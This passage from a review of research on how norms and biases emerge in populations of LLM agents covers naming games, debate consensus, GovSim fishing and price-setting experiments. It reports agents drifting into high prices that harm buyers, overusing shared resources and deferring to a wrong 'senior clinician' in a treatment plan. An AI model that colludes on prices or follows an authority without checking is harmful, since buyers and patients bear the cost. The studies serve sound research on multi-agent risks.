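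To find the cause, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and tracked the early choices of Llama 3.1 agents. In 10,000 first choices, agents with no memory picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. In their second meeting, agents repeated a letter that had worked and nearly always switched after a mismatch. They did this almost equally for both letters, and M's average share was 48.7%.

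The difference appeared in the third meeting. The table pairs each likely history with its mirror image, in which Q and M are swapped. If an agent treated the letters alike, the two percentages in each row would be equal.

| First two meetings | Chance of M next | The same with letters swapped | Chance of Q next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played Q against M, then M against Q | 55% | Played M against Q, then Q against M | 15% |
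| Played Q against M, then both played M | 100% | Played M against Q, then both played Q | 99.6% |
| Both played Q, then played Q against M | 94% | Both played M, then played M against Q | 84% |
| Both played M twice | 99.9% | Both played Q twice | 98.9% |

Agents now picked M 56.3% of the time, averaged over the eight histories. Nearly four fifths of this lean toward M comes from agents that had failed twice (the top row). They were close to undecided after one order of failures and picked M 85% of the time after the other. From then on, agents were more likely to match on M than on Q, and because they repeat what works, the lean grew until M was the convention.

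The claim that no single agent prefers the norm is therefore true only of agents with an empty memory. After two meetings, individual agents do lean towards M, and a tester could discover this by giving one agent invented histories, without running a population. Collective bias comes from how the model responds to histories that normally arise only through interaction, not from an extra force acting on the group. Standard bias tests omit these histories because they question a model once, with no memory of earlier meetings.

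### Amplified, created and reversed

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested single models in this way and used the results to study much larger groups. (Ariel Flint is listed as Ashery on the earlier paper.) An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings can have 1,365 different histories. For each history, the researchers extracted the model's probability of choosing each word. Simulated agents then chose words according to these stored probabilities.

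Simulating the agents from stored probabilities, instead of querying the model at every meeting, seems sound. For one model and word pair, the researchers compared the stored probabilities with 1,000 actual answers for each of 64 histories. They found significant differences for four histories, about as many as chance alone would produce. In the three cases they compared, populations that queried the model at every meeting also closely matched the simulated ones.

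Researchers tested four models on eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive. Interaction in groups of 24 changed individual bias in different ways. With "American" and "Mexican", agents running GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 leaned towards "Mexican" when alone, and more strongly in groups. With "White" and "African", single agents were neutral but groups favoured "African". With "straight" and "gay", single agents favoured "straight" but groups favoured "gay".

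Models with nearly the same individual tendencies could also settle on opposite norms as populations. Given a choice between "her" and "his", populations of Qwen or Phi-4 agents settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his".

These results show that a model's answers in isolation can poorly predict a group's bias, even its direction. The words are only labels in this game, and a population that settles on "gay" is not treating anybody better or worse, so the results are not evidence that agents discriminate.

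### Why large groups become predictable

For every model and word pair that Flint and colleagues tested, the favoured word won more often as the group grew. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 0.626 to 0.720, 0.981 and 1.00 across four increasing group sizes. Above a threshold group size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Group size could also change the direction of the bias, as with Llama, whose reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more.

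Some large Llama groups never agreed at all. Given "old" and "young", or "less" and "more", they remained a mixture of both words.

In a small group, a few chance matches early on can fill most agents' memories with one word, and the group settles on it within a few rounds. In a large group, chance outcomes in different pairs tend to cancel out, while the bias in the agents' responses always favors the same word.

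Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, derived a formula for this change from a simplified model. A speaker sends a label, and the listener shifts its own probabilities towards it. When there are two labels and the group starts evenly divided, the chance that the favoured label wins is approximately

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Γ)), with Γ = mNh/α.

N is the number of agents, m is the number of labels in each message, α is the fraction of the way a listener moves towards a message, and h is the speakers' bias. The outcome is nearly random when Γ is far below 1 and nearly certain when Γ is far above 1. The shift between the two occurs at a group size of around α/(mh).

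Take h = 0.02, which makes an undecided speaker choose the favoured label 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. If each message contains one label and moves the listener halfway, the formula gives these results:

| Agents | Chance that the favoured label wins |
|---|---|
| 8 | 58% |
| 24 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 800 | over 99.9% |

A test with 10,000 first choices would usually miss a bias of half a percentage point. Agents described as "individually unbiased" may therefore have a bias too small to detect, which a large enough group will still amplify. For Llama 3.1 with Q and M, the uneven responses in the third meeting better explain the collective bias, because they are far larger than any bias the test of first choices could have missed.

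Tanaka also ran the game with GPT-4o agents, which named an object "Dog" or "Cat" with no points at stake. Either label could win among eight agents, but "Cat" consistently won among 800. In further runs with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of meetings needed for agreement grew roughly with the square of the group's size, as the model predicts. Tanaka concludes that agreement among LLM agents is not in itself evidence that they reasoned their way to an answer, because amplified chance can also produce it.

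### What remains of early accidents

Given these results, the claim that early accidents decide which norm wins holds only for small groups. If the institute has twelve booking agents, their first clashes may well settle whether earlier or shorter jobs go first, and a neighbouring institute with the same software may end up with the other rule. With thousands of agents that start blank and mix freely, the first clashes would hardly matter, and the same rule would probably win at both institutes.

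The starting state can still matter in a large group. Flint and colleagues calculated how an infinitely large population would respond to a small disturbance. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, agreement on either word was stable in all eleven word pairs. A blank start always led to the favoured word, but a population that began in agreement on the other word would have kept it. For Llama agents, agreement on the disfavoured word was unstable in most pairs, so even a unanimous population would drift away from it. In an experiment by Ashery and colleagues, Llama 3.1 populations did abandon the weaker letter without any outside pressure.

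Agent populations in real use rarely start with no history. A new agent may read old logs, copy settings or join a group that already has a convention. In a large population, path dependence is therefore more likely to come from this inherited state than from chance in the first few interactions.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* counts a regularity as a norm only if similar populations can reach different regularities from similar starts. Populations above the size threshold cannot, so the paper classes their outcome as "social scaffolding", a pattern that the structure of the interaction fixes in advance. By that definition, the same word could be a norm among 20 agents but not among 20,000. The definition used here is less strict and covers both groups, since agents in each use the word because they expect others to. The distinction still matters in practice because, if the outcome is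 fixed in advance, a developer can find it by testing before release, and every large group on the same model is likely to share it, including any fault it has.

### Biased consensus in debates

Choosing arbitrary letters and words is very different from making decisions that matter to people. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, studied a method developers use to improve answers. Several agents answer a question separately, see one another's answers, and revise their own over several rounds.

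In one task, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built share portfolios, and Okawa measured how much of the money went to American companies. In another, six identical agents judged pairs of answers, one written by GPT-3.5 and one by GPT-4. The bias in this second task was a model's tendency to prefer its own writing. The outcome depended on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At low temperatures, modest leanings in the first round became a biased consensus within one or two more rounds, and the decisions got worse, with lower investment returns and less agreement with human judges. At higher temperatures, the groups resisted the initial bias better.

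In a third task, which concerned gender, agents had to assign duties, such as coordinating a security detail or arranging food and drinks, to either Jane or John. Okawa directly raised the probability of one answer by an adjustable amount. At low temperatures, even a small increase made the agents nearly unanimous, while higher temperatures suppressed the effect.

Okawa counts any lopsided consensus on this task as bias, because neither name is the correct answer. But the main score does not depend on which name the panel chooses. A panel that agreed unanimously on each duty, but assigned half of them to Jane and half to John at random, would score as high as one that always gave John the security work. The result is therefore better evidence that debate amplifies an existing leaning than that groups of agents develop gender stereotypes.

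Okawa explains the results with a formula related to the conformity formula in the previous section. The pull towards consensus grows with conformity and with the number of agents each one observes, and weakens with temperature. Estimates for eleven models differed widely. Llama models showed little gender bias of their own but clear conformity, so they could pass on a bias from elsewhere. The GPT models had negative conformity estimates, meaning that they tended to move away from the majority. This is hard to reconcile with the near-unanimity of GPT-4.1 Nano agents in the same study, so the estimates for single models should be treated with caution.

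Mixing models weakened the effect. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is an even split, groups of three identical agents ended between −0.7 and 0.5 as Okawa varied the push. A group with one GPT-4.1 agent, one Llama agent and one DeepSeek agent ended between −0.5 and 0.2. Mixing helps because the models respond differently to the same majority, so it would help less when models share leanings, as they did in the conformity experiments.

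### Are the agents repeating what they have read?

Models are trained on text that includes decades of research on coordination. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents of Ashery and colleagues may just have reproduced what their training data said about such games. They gave 14 models the original description of the game and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most identified it as a coordination game and said that repeating a successful choice is the best move. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that a rule in the experiment's code strips an agent's list down to the last matched word, which would make convergence trivial.

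In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli asked the models whether they faced one partner or a whole population, and the models always said one partner. An agent that followed the textbook advice for two players would keep the first name that worked. In a population, this would prevent agreement because different pairs match on different names at first. The researchers add that a memorised script could not explain why committed minorities sometimes overturned a convention, or why the favoured letter differed between models.

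The objection about the code is the weaker of the two. Flint and colleagues' simulated agents base their choices only on the last five meetings, so they have no word lists to strip down, yet they still converge and show collective bias.

The point about training data is partly right. Nothing in the game distinguishes M from Q, so a model's uneven treatment of them must come from its training. But knowing the theory of coordination games gives an agent no reason to pick M, because the theory treats all names alike. Familiarity with the theory may explain why the models agree so readily, but not which name they agree on or why groups sometimes reverse their members' preference.

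Leakage also matters less for studying AI risks than for studying people. If agents settle on a biased rule because they have read about conventions, the rule still affects whoever depends on those agents. Leakage does matter when generalising to other tasks, because agents may coordinate faster in a game they recognise than in unfamiliar work without points. *In Search of Machine Normativity* makes a related objection, that the experimenters rewarded matching, so their results cannot show which norms agents would form without a reward. Tanaka's agents did agree without a reward, though only in a task where all they had to do was give a name.

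### An audit of experiments on LLM societies

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) asks how far such simulations can support claims about human behaviour. The name stands for six requirements:

- **Profile:** agents differ in background or character.
- **Interaction:** agents respond to one another rather than to figures the researcher made up.
- **Memory:** agents carry information from one round to the next.
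- **Minimal control:** the prompt does not push agents towards the expected result.
- **Unawareness:** the model cannot work out what the experiment is about.
- **Realism:** researchers check the results against data from real people.

The September 2026 version of the audit covers 576 studies from 350 papers. Of these studies, 91.1% broke at least one of the six requirements, 14 (2.4%) met all six, and the rest did not report enough to judge. When six recent models read the instructions, they identified the aim of the experiment in 65.2% of cases. Among the 27 studies of how norms, institutions and culture emerge, 40% of those with enough information met the unawareness requirement and 24% met the realism requirement.

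These figures do not refute the work on collective bias. The audit exempts studies of group behavior among machines if the studies make no claim about people, and Ashery and colleagues state that they do not use LLM agents as stand-ins for humans. Their identical agents would fail the profile requirement, but they resemble the agents of a company that runs 500 copies of one model.

The audit's repeat experiments are more relevant. One repeated an experiment in which a model saw only a count of how many others chose each answer, and often switched to the majority. When the model instead had to learn the others' views from a round-table discussion, it switched significantly less, and in some set-ups the effect disappeared. The conformity experiments and Okawa's debates present the other agents' answers as a plain list, so they may overstate how strongly agents follow one another in ordinary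 conversation. They are still a fair guide to systems that work the same way, such as a panel of AI judges in which each agent sees the others' verdicts before giving its own.

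## Inefficient norms: how a group settles on a rule that is worse for everyone

An inefficient norm, such as the booking agents' wasteful one-hour blocks, is worse for every agent than another norm they could sustain, whereas a merely arbitrary or unequal norm need not be. The definition counts only the agents that share the norm, so a norm can suit them and still harm outsiders. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which three LLM agents competed over ten rounds to sell identical goods that cost each of them 10 to supply. The cheapest seller won each sale. The agents could message one another, but no prompt mentioned fixing prices. Under plain instructions, prices climbed or stayed high in one run out of five. This rose to three out of five when the prompt also gave the agents a patient personality and told them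 to value long-term returns, though the advice about long-term returns had no such effect by itself. High prices harm the buyers but increase the sellers' profits, so the norm is not inefficient for the sellers.

### Why the worse norm can be the safer choice

Suppose the booking agents can use two-hour blocks (A) or one-hour blocks (B). If a two-hour agent meets a one-hour agent, the one-hour agent cuts the longer job off halfway and that job's work is lost. The one-hour agent starts late but finishes. The table shows what an agent gets from each combination.

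| | The other agent uses A | The other agent uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent uses A** | 4 | 0 |
| **Agent uses B** | 2 | 3 |

Both norms are stable because an agent loses by switching alone. Its payoff falls from 4 to 2 if it abandons A and from 3 to 0 if it abandons B. A is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning that both agents get more from it than from B. B is the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in a symmetric game like this means that it is the better choice for an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to choose A or B. Such an agent can expect 2 from A and 2.5 from B. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

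If a share p of the population uses A, an agent can expect 4p from A and 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p from B. A is better only if p is greater than 0.6. Agents that learn from experience will therefore drift towards B if less than 60% of the population starts with A, including from an even split, although they would all earn one more point per meeting if they settled on A than if they settled on B.

A modest improvement in the better norm would not change this. The tipping point is 3/(a + 1), where a is what two A users get from meeting each other, so A would win from an even split only if it were worth more than 5, against 3 for B. The outcome depends just as much on what happens when agents fail to match. If the one-hour agent also lost its work in a mismatch, so that both agents got 0, the tipping point would fall to 43%, and A would win from an even split at its current value.

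### Mistakes and the long run

In the model so far, a population that reaches B stays there. But agents sometimes misread a message or try something new, and enough of these mistakes at once can push a group past the tipping point. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) studied a finite population in which successful strategies spread and random changes of behaviour never stop. They found that in games with two options and two stable norms, the population spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant norm in the long run as mistakes become rare. According to *Coalitional stochastic stability*, the economist Peyton Young published the same prediction that year. A norm is called stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends at it does not shrink to zero as mistakes become rare.

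This happens because B takes more mistakes to overturn than A. For example, 11 agents might each choose the better reply to the previous round's split between A and B, but pick the other option by mistake 10% of the time. If the group is using B, at least seven agents must make a mistake in the same round before A becomes the better reply, which happens about once in 44,000 rounds. If the group is using A, five mistakes are enough, which happens about once in 360 rounds. The group therefore spends about 99% of its time using B, the worse norm.

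These waiting times grow very quickly with group size. With 51 agents, a group using A would keep it for about 175 million rounds on average, and a group using B for about a billion billion. Ellison (1993) made this objection in general form in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*. In a large population where anyone can meet anyone, history largely decides which norm agents follow over any realistic period, and the long-run result is a poor guide to which one they follow.

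Ellison also found that a population can reach its long-run norm much sooner when agents deal with only a few neighbours. Suppose the agents form a ring and each meets only the two beside it. An agent between an A user and a B user averages 2 from A and 2.5 from B, so it picks B. If two adjacent agents switch to B by mistake, each keeps B because the other is using it. Their outer neighbours then switch too, and B spreads around the whole ring. Two mistakes are enough whether the ring has 11 agents or 11,000. A good norm that would be safe in a large, well-mixed population could therefore be fragile in a system where each agent passes work to the same few partners.

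The long-run result also assumes that mistakes are equally likely under both norms. According to *Coalitional stochastic stability*, Bergin and Lipman proved in 1996 that any stable state can prevail in the long run, given the right mistake rates. If the 11 agents made mistakes 10% of the time while using B but only 2% while using A, perhaps because they had more to lose under A, they would spend about 94% of their time at A.

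LLM agents probably depart from some norms by mistake more often than from others. In the conformity formula of De Marzo and colleagues, with β = 2 and a bias of 0.2 towards A, an agent chooses B 0.8% of the time when everyone else chooses A, and chooses A 3.9% of the time when everyone else chooses B. A model's bias could therefore matter as much as the payoffs, and it could favour either the better norm or the worse one.

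### Punishment can sustain almost any rule

One-hour blocks need no enforcement, because an agent that abandons them alone loses 3 points. Punishment can also sustain rules that agents would otherwise drop at once. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) shows that punishment can allow cooperation or any other behavior to evolve in sizable groups.

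Suppose the booking agents have a rule that each must greet all the others before making a booking. An agent loses 1 point by greeting, and nobody benefits. If the others refuse to swap slots with an agent that skips the greeting, and it loses 3 points as a result, it does better to greet. The agents that refuse also lose something, say half a point each, but they still do better to punish if others refuse swaps with anyone who doesn't. These incentives are the same whatever the rule requires, so they can sustain useless greetings as well as they can sustain handing back unused machine time.

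Like Axelrod's metanorm, the rule about punishing non-punishers needs enforcing too, but a single rule can cover every level if agents punish anyone who should have punished and did not. Once everyone complies, agents rarely have to carry out the threat, so it costs them little to maintain. This explains how a useless rule can last, but not how enough agents come to enforce it in the first place. (The same refusals can shut out newcomers who don't know the rule.)

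Henrich and Boyd (2001) offer another answer to the problem of agents who cooperate but leave the punishing to others. They argue that a weak tendency to copy the majority can sustain punishment, because punishers lose very little when almost nobody needs punishing. Many LLM agents have a stronger tendency to do so, so copying could also sustain punishment among them, whether the rule being enforced is good or bad.

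### Enforcing a rule that most agents oppose

Agents may even enforce a rule they would rather be without. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) models a population in which a few fanatics support a norm and the vast majority oppose it. In the Hans Christian Andersen story behind the title, courtiers praise clothes that nobody can see. Macy explains elsewhere that people go along with the pretence because they fear criticism, but that it is harder to see why anyone who sees no clothes would criticise others for saying so. In the model, agents under pressure may enforce the norm to make their own support look sincere. This puts pressure on other agents in turn, so enforcement can spread without a ruler to start it.

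Whether the norm spreads depends on what agents can see. If 20 of 1,000 agents are fanatics and everyone sees everyone, fanatics make up 2% of what each agent sees, and few agents give in. If each agent sees only four neighbours, a single fanatic among them makes up 25% of what it sees. Centola and colleagues found that unpopular norms could not take over a fully connected network, but could emerge in one neighbourhood and spread from there. Adding fanatics, or links between distant parts of the network, made this less likely. The effect of the links makes sense, because agents can then see that most of the population is not enforcing the norm.

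The conformity experiments give partial evidence that LLM agents can behave in this way. Some populations kept an opinion that their members leaned against, but the agents could not punish one another, so the experiments show compliance without enforcement. The model also depends on a difference between what agents privately want and what they show in public. For an LLM agent, the nearest equivalent is the difference between what it chooses alone and what it chooses in a group.

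*Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms* describes models in which incentives to work for the common good lead a group's members to enforce norms that oppose it. This could happen among agents, for example when they compete for a prize. If the institute gave extra hours to whichever agent handed back the most machine time, each agent would gain when the others handed back less, and might refuse favours to those that handed back a lot.

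### When pointless rules help

A pointless rule does not always make a group worse off. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained agents to forage for berries by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Some berries were poisonous, but the harm was delayed, so agents struggled to connect it with what they had eaten. Agents did better when eating the poisonous berries was taboo, because punishment by other agents gave them an earlier signal.

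The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry. Agents learned faster and more reliably to punish violations and obey taboos, and they got better results in the middle stages of learning. This is probably because a second taboo gives agents more occasions to punish and to learn from punishment. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the researchers, and other colleagues had earlier argued that silly rules also help members judge whether a group enforces its rules at all. An agent that sees others punish a trivial breach can expect them to punish a serious one.

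The harmless-berry taboo is an inefficient norm if the agents could drop it and still enforce the ban on poison, because they would all be better off with more berries to eat. If dropping it would weaken enforcement, they could not sustain a ban on poison alone, and the taboo is worth keeping. The taboo's benefit in the middle stages suggests that the same rule can go from worth keeping to inefficient as agents learn. The experiment is a weaker guide to LLM agents, which have read about rules and punishment before they meet and may not need the practice that the taboo provides.

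### Overfishing, underfishing and starting conditions

Shared resources offer a direct test of whether LLM agents reach efficient norms. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents running on the same model share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake starts with 100 tons of fish, its maximum. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone caught, and talk. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses. Otherwise the remaining fish double, up to the maximum. The agents can therefore catch a total of 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, indefinitely. Two other versions, about grazing and pollution, use the same mathematics.

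Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, all now old. The table shows some of the results, with 15 runs per model. A group that never overused the resource could earn 120 units per agent, and an equality score of 100 means all agents earned the same amount.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Units per agent | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 | 66.0 | 94 |
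| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 | 58.5 | 91 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 6.6 | 62.4 | 94 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 | 36.3 | 90 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 | 31.5 | 91 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 91 |

Claude 3 Haiku agents shared almost as equally as GPT-4o agents, but they used up the resource in the first month and got a sixth of what was possible. This outcome was clearly inefficient without being very unequal, though it is not a clear example of an inefficient norm, because a group that fails in its first month has had no time to form one. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to agents' inability to work out the long-term effects of what they take.

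Their remedy supports that explanation. They added a sentence to the prompt about what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount, and groups survived significantly longer. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording, which includes the largest amount that agents can take without shrinking the stock. The researchers present this as moral reasoning, in which people ask what would happen if everybody acted as they do. But the sentence also saves the agents from having to calculate the limit themselves, so the improvement may have little to do with morality.

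Groups that reached a sustainable norm could lose it. In one test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a norm before a fifth joined. The fifth had instructions to maximise its own profit and no information about the earlier months. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, and the average gain fell from 66.0 to 34.8 units. In some runs, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less. Overall, communication reduced overuse by 21%.

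GovSim agents knew exactly how the resource grew and what they would gain. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, withheld this information, so that agents had to learn the consequences of fishing from experience. Each round had four parts:

1. Agents decide how much effort to put into fishing, then eat a fixed amount of their catch.
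2. Each agent may punish another, at a cost to itself.
3. Agents see how some of the others are doing and may learn from those that do well.
4. Each agent proposes a rule for the group in ordinary language, and the group votes on which one to adopt.

A run ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the stock collapsed or an agent starved. The researchers tested seven models, with ten runs for each combination of conditions. Agents began with altruistic beliefs such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", with selfish ones, or with a mixture. The fish stock grew by at most 5% of the lake's capacity per round in the harsh setting and 15% in the rich one, and it grew fastest when the lake was half full.

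In the harsh setting, groups of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer if they started out altruistic, while groups of smaller models soon overfished whatever their initial beliefs. In the rich setting, DeepSeek-R1 groups often survived close to the full 50 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups typically lasted about 30, largely regardless of their initial beliefs. Some altruistic groups of smaller models did worse than selfish ones because they caught too little and starved, even though the lake had enough fish to feed them.

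Starving beside a healthy lake is a clearer example of an inefficient norm than overfishing in the first month, because the agents agreed on a rule and followed it, and a higher limit would have left them all better off. Such a rule can look successful for a long time. If an agent has 6 units of fish in reserve, needs 2 per round and catches 1.8, it loses 0.2 per round, so its reserve lasts 30 rounds while the lake stays full. This slow decline may also explain why the Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups failed when they did, since they settled on cautious limits and a low catch. GPT-4o groups hardly changed their target, whereas DeepSeek-R1 groups adjusted theirs early and cautiously raised it after round 40.

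In the rich setting, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival time, while the initial beliefs (the mix of altruistic and selfish agents) explained 2%. In the harsh setting, the figures were 6% and 2%, and the effect of the beliefs depended on the model. This limits how far the results support path dependence, because a group's norm seems to come more from the model's tendencies than from the group's starting beliefs, at least over 50 rounds.

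Gupta and colleagues also removed parts of the simulation to see which ones helped groups last. Groups that could neither learn from others nor vote on a rule lasted 16.2 rounds on average, against 21.0 in the comparison runs. Groups that learned from others but did not vote lasted 17.6 rounds. Groups that voted without learning from others lasted 27.1 rounds, and 38.2 if they had started out selfish. Imitation can do harm here because the agent with the most fish may be the one emptying the lake. With voting alone, however, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, about half as long as groups of the other models tested.

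Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, found more dependence on starting conditions. Twelve agents on the same model each started with 10 units and met in pairs for 12 rounds. One agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation. Before deciding, the giver learned what share the recipient had given in the previous round, and some of what the recipient's earlier partners had given. After each game, the best-performing half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

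Agents end with 10 units each if nobody gives anything, and with an average of 30,720 if everyone always gives everything. GPT-4o groups became less generous over the generations, and in one example the opening gift fell from 20% of an agent's units to 6%. Gemini 1.5 Flash groups sometimes improved and then crashed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups became much more generous in three of five runs. First-generation agents gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two.

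Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group that starts below some threshold of generosity is bound to end up with members who are ungenerous to each other. This fits the stag hunt, where a few percentage points on either side of the tipping point decide which norm wins. But even if initial generosity had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that the two groups that failed were also the two that started out least generous, so five runs are suggestive at best. The experiment would be more convincing if the researchers had set the first generation's generosity themselves.

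In another version, agents could give up some of what they had to take away twice that amount from their partner. Claude groups used this option in only 0.06% of meetings and did somewhat better when it was available. Gemini groups used it in 14.29% of meetings and ended up much poorer than without it.

### Deferring to majorities and authorities

A group can also have a bad rule for making decisions, such as "go with the majority" or "trust the senior member". These rules are useful when majorities and senior members tend to be right. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang et al., ICML) tested what happens when the majority or the senior member is wrong.

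In one experiment, ten agents judged whether a news story was true, and another agent summarised the evidence and gave a verdict. The story was false, but seven agents relied on popular outlets that had spread it. The other three relied on specialist sources that had corrected it. After five rounds of discussion, the final verdict was wrong in six of ten runs. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the majority's influence, but they did not repeat the test with most agents relying on the specialist sources. The seven agents kept stressing their outlets' popularity and authority, which may have swayed the summarising agent instead.

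Another experiment did vary the majority. Agents discussed how to fix a phone that was overheating because of a software fault. Analysts who had read customer reviews favoured slowing down the processor, while engineers who had found the fault favoured patching the software, which was the right remedy. A moderator made the decision, starting from a preference the researchers had given it. The researchers ran each version four times.

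| Majority | Moderator's initial preference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 engineers (right) | Slow the processor (wrong) | Moderator switched to the patch in 3 of 4 runs |
| 7 analysts (wrong) | Patch the software (right) | Moderator switched to slowing the processor in 4 of 4 runs |

The moderator followed the majority in both cases, which corrected a mistake in one version and caused one in the other. But the engineers' evidence seems to have had some effect even when they were outnumbered. When the majority shared the moderator's initial preference, 97.5% of the moderator's statements supported that preference if it was right, but only 66.6% if it was wrong.

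Deference to authority had a larger effect. Five agents worked in sequence on a patient's treatment plan. The second recommended the correct plan based on clinical guidelines, and the third, which played a senior clinician with strong biases, recommended a wrong one. The fourth checked for errors and the fifth wrote the final plan, which was correct in all ten runs. In another ten runs, the researchers told the last two agents that the third was highly experienced, while also noting that authorities can be wrong, and the final plan was always the wrong one that the third had recommended.

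Errors rose from none to ten out of ten, but every run within each condition had the same pattern of choices, so the result is good evidence about that prompt and weaker evidence about how often agents defer to authority in general. The agents also worked through each case only once, so they had no chance to develop a norm, and the researchers supplied the cue. A similar cue could arise without a designer if agents kept records of one another's past successes and began to treat a high score as a reason not to check.

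## Entrenchment and sudden change

Suppose the booking agents settled on one-hour blocks because an old machine restarted every hour. The institute has since replaced the machine, but the agents still book single hours and lose ten minutes of each to loading data. This is an example of entrenchment, which concerns why a population stays with a norm rather than how it arrived there (path dependence).

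### When a lasting norm is entrenched

A norm is entrenched only if it has outlasted its original cause or prevents a better norm from replacing it, and only the second is necessarily harmful. If "earlier request first" began because an old booking log sorted requests by time, and the institute no longer uses that log, the rule has outlasted its cause without hurting anyone. A norm can also last for years without being entrenched. "Earlier request first" may last because it still settles every clash and no other rule would do better. Agents need this kind of stability because they could not predict each other's behavior if a norm changed every week.

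Knowing about a better norm is often not enough to bring it about. According to *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, people who change first often end up worse off, even when everyone has reason to change. For example, an agent that tries two-hour blocks alone loses 3 points, so every agent could want the change and none would start it.

### Why removing the cause may not be enough

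Hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on its past, so undoing a change takes more than removing its cause. For example, a ball resting in the left of two dips in a board doesn't move when the board tilts slightly. A steeper tilt sends it over the ridge into the right dip, where it stays when the board is level again. To get it back, someone has to tilt the board the other way.

In the conformity formula, the agents' bias h corresponds to the tilt, and the limit of about 0.27 for β = 2 is the tilt at which the ball goes over the ridge. Suppose an instruction from the institute gave the agents a bias of 0.3 towards one-hour blocks, and the institute then deletes it, leaving no bias. About 98% of the agents still choose one-hour blocks because the others do. New instructions that slightly favour two-hour blocks lower that share only a little. But once the bias towards two-hour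 blocks passes 0.27, the share drops from about 85% to under 1%.

Some populations change smoothly instead. If β is 1 or less, there is only one dip, and support follows the bias up and down. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter’s threshold model for social tipping* finds a similar division in a model of people who act once enough of their contacts do. The share who act rises gradually under some conditions and jumps under others.

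De Marzo and colleagues tested LLM agents for hysteresis. They added agents that always supported one opinion to a population of 50, and later removed them. With "gender self-identification" against "biological sex classification", 35 added agents moved the population to biological sex classification, and it stayed there after they left. With "renewable energy" against "non-renewable energy", the population returned to renewable energy once the added agents left, even when there had been 225 of them. The results differ because only the first question has two stable outcomes.

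In another test, the researchers gradually changed the number of fixed agents from 30 on one side to none, then to 30 on the other side, and back again. Over part of this range, the same number of fixed agents could coincide with either majority, depending on which side had been stronger before. This test may exaggerate the effect, because the population had only 50 steps to adjust to each new number. If a step is one agent's choice, as in the rest of the study, each agent chose about once. A population that was merely slow to react would show the same pattern. The removal experiment is better evidence, because the pressure was completely gone and one population returned while the other did not.

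These agents had no memory, but each one's answer became part of the list that the next agent read, so the list preserved the group's past choices. After a few hundred steps, new answers had replaced nearly all the old ones, but most of them matched the old answers because each agent had followed the majority it saw.

Replacing such agents one at a time with fresh copies would change nothing, because the program making each choice already has no memory of earlier choices. Clearing the list would end the norm at once.

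### How many agents it takes to change a norm

A norm's critical mass is the smallest share of agents that must hold firmly to an alternative for the whole population to switch to it. A norm with a larger critical mass is more stable.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how large a minority must be to overturn a convention among people. They recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in random pairs and typed a name for a picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers introduced people who always used a different name. In the five groups where these people made up 21% or less, on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end.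 In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the others switched. In one case, adding a single person to the minority was enough to change the outcome from failure to success.

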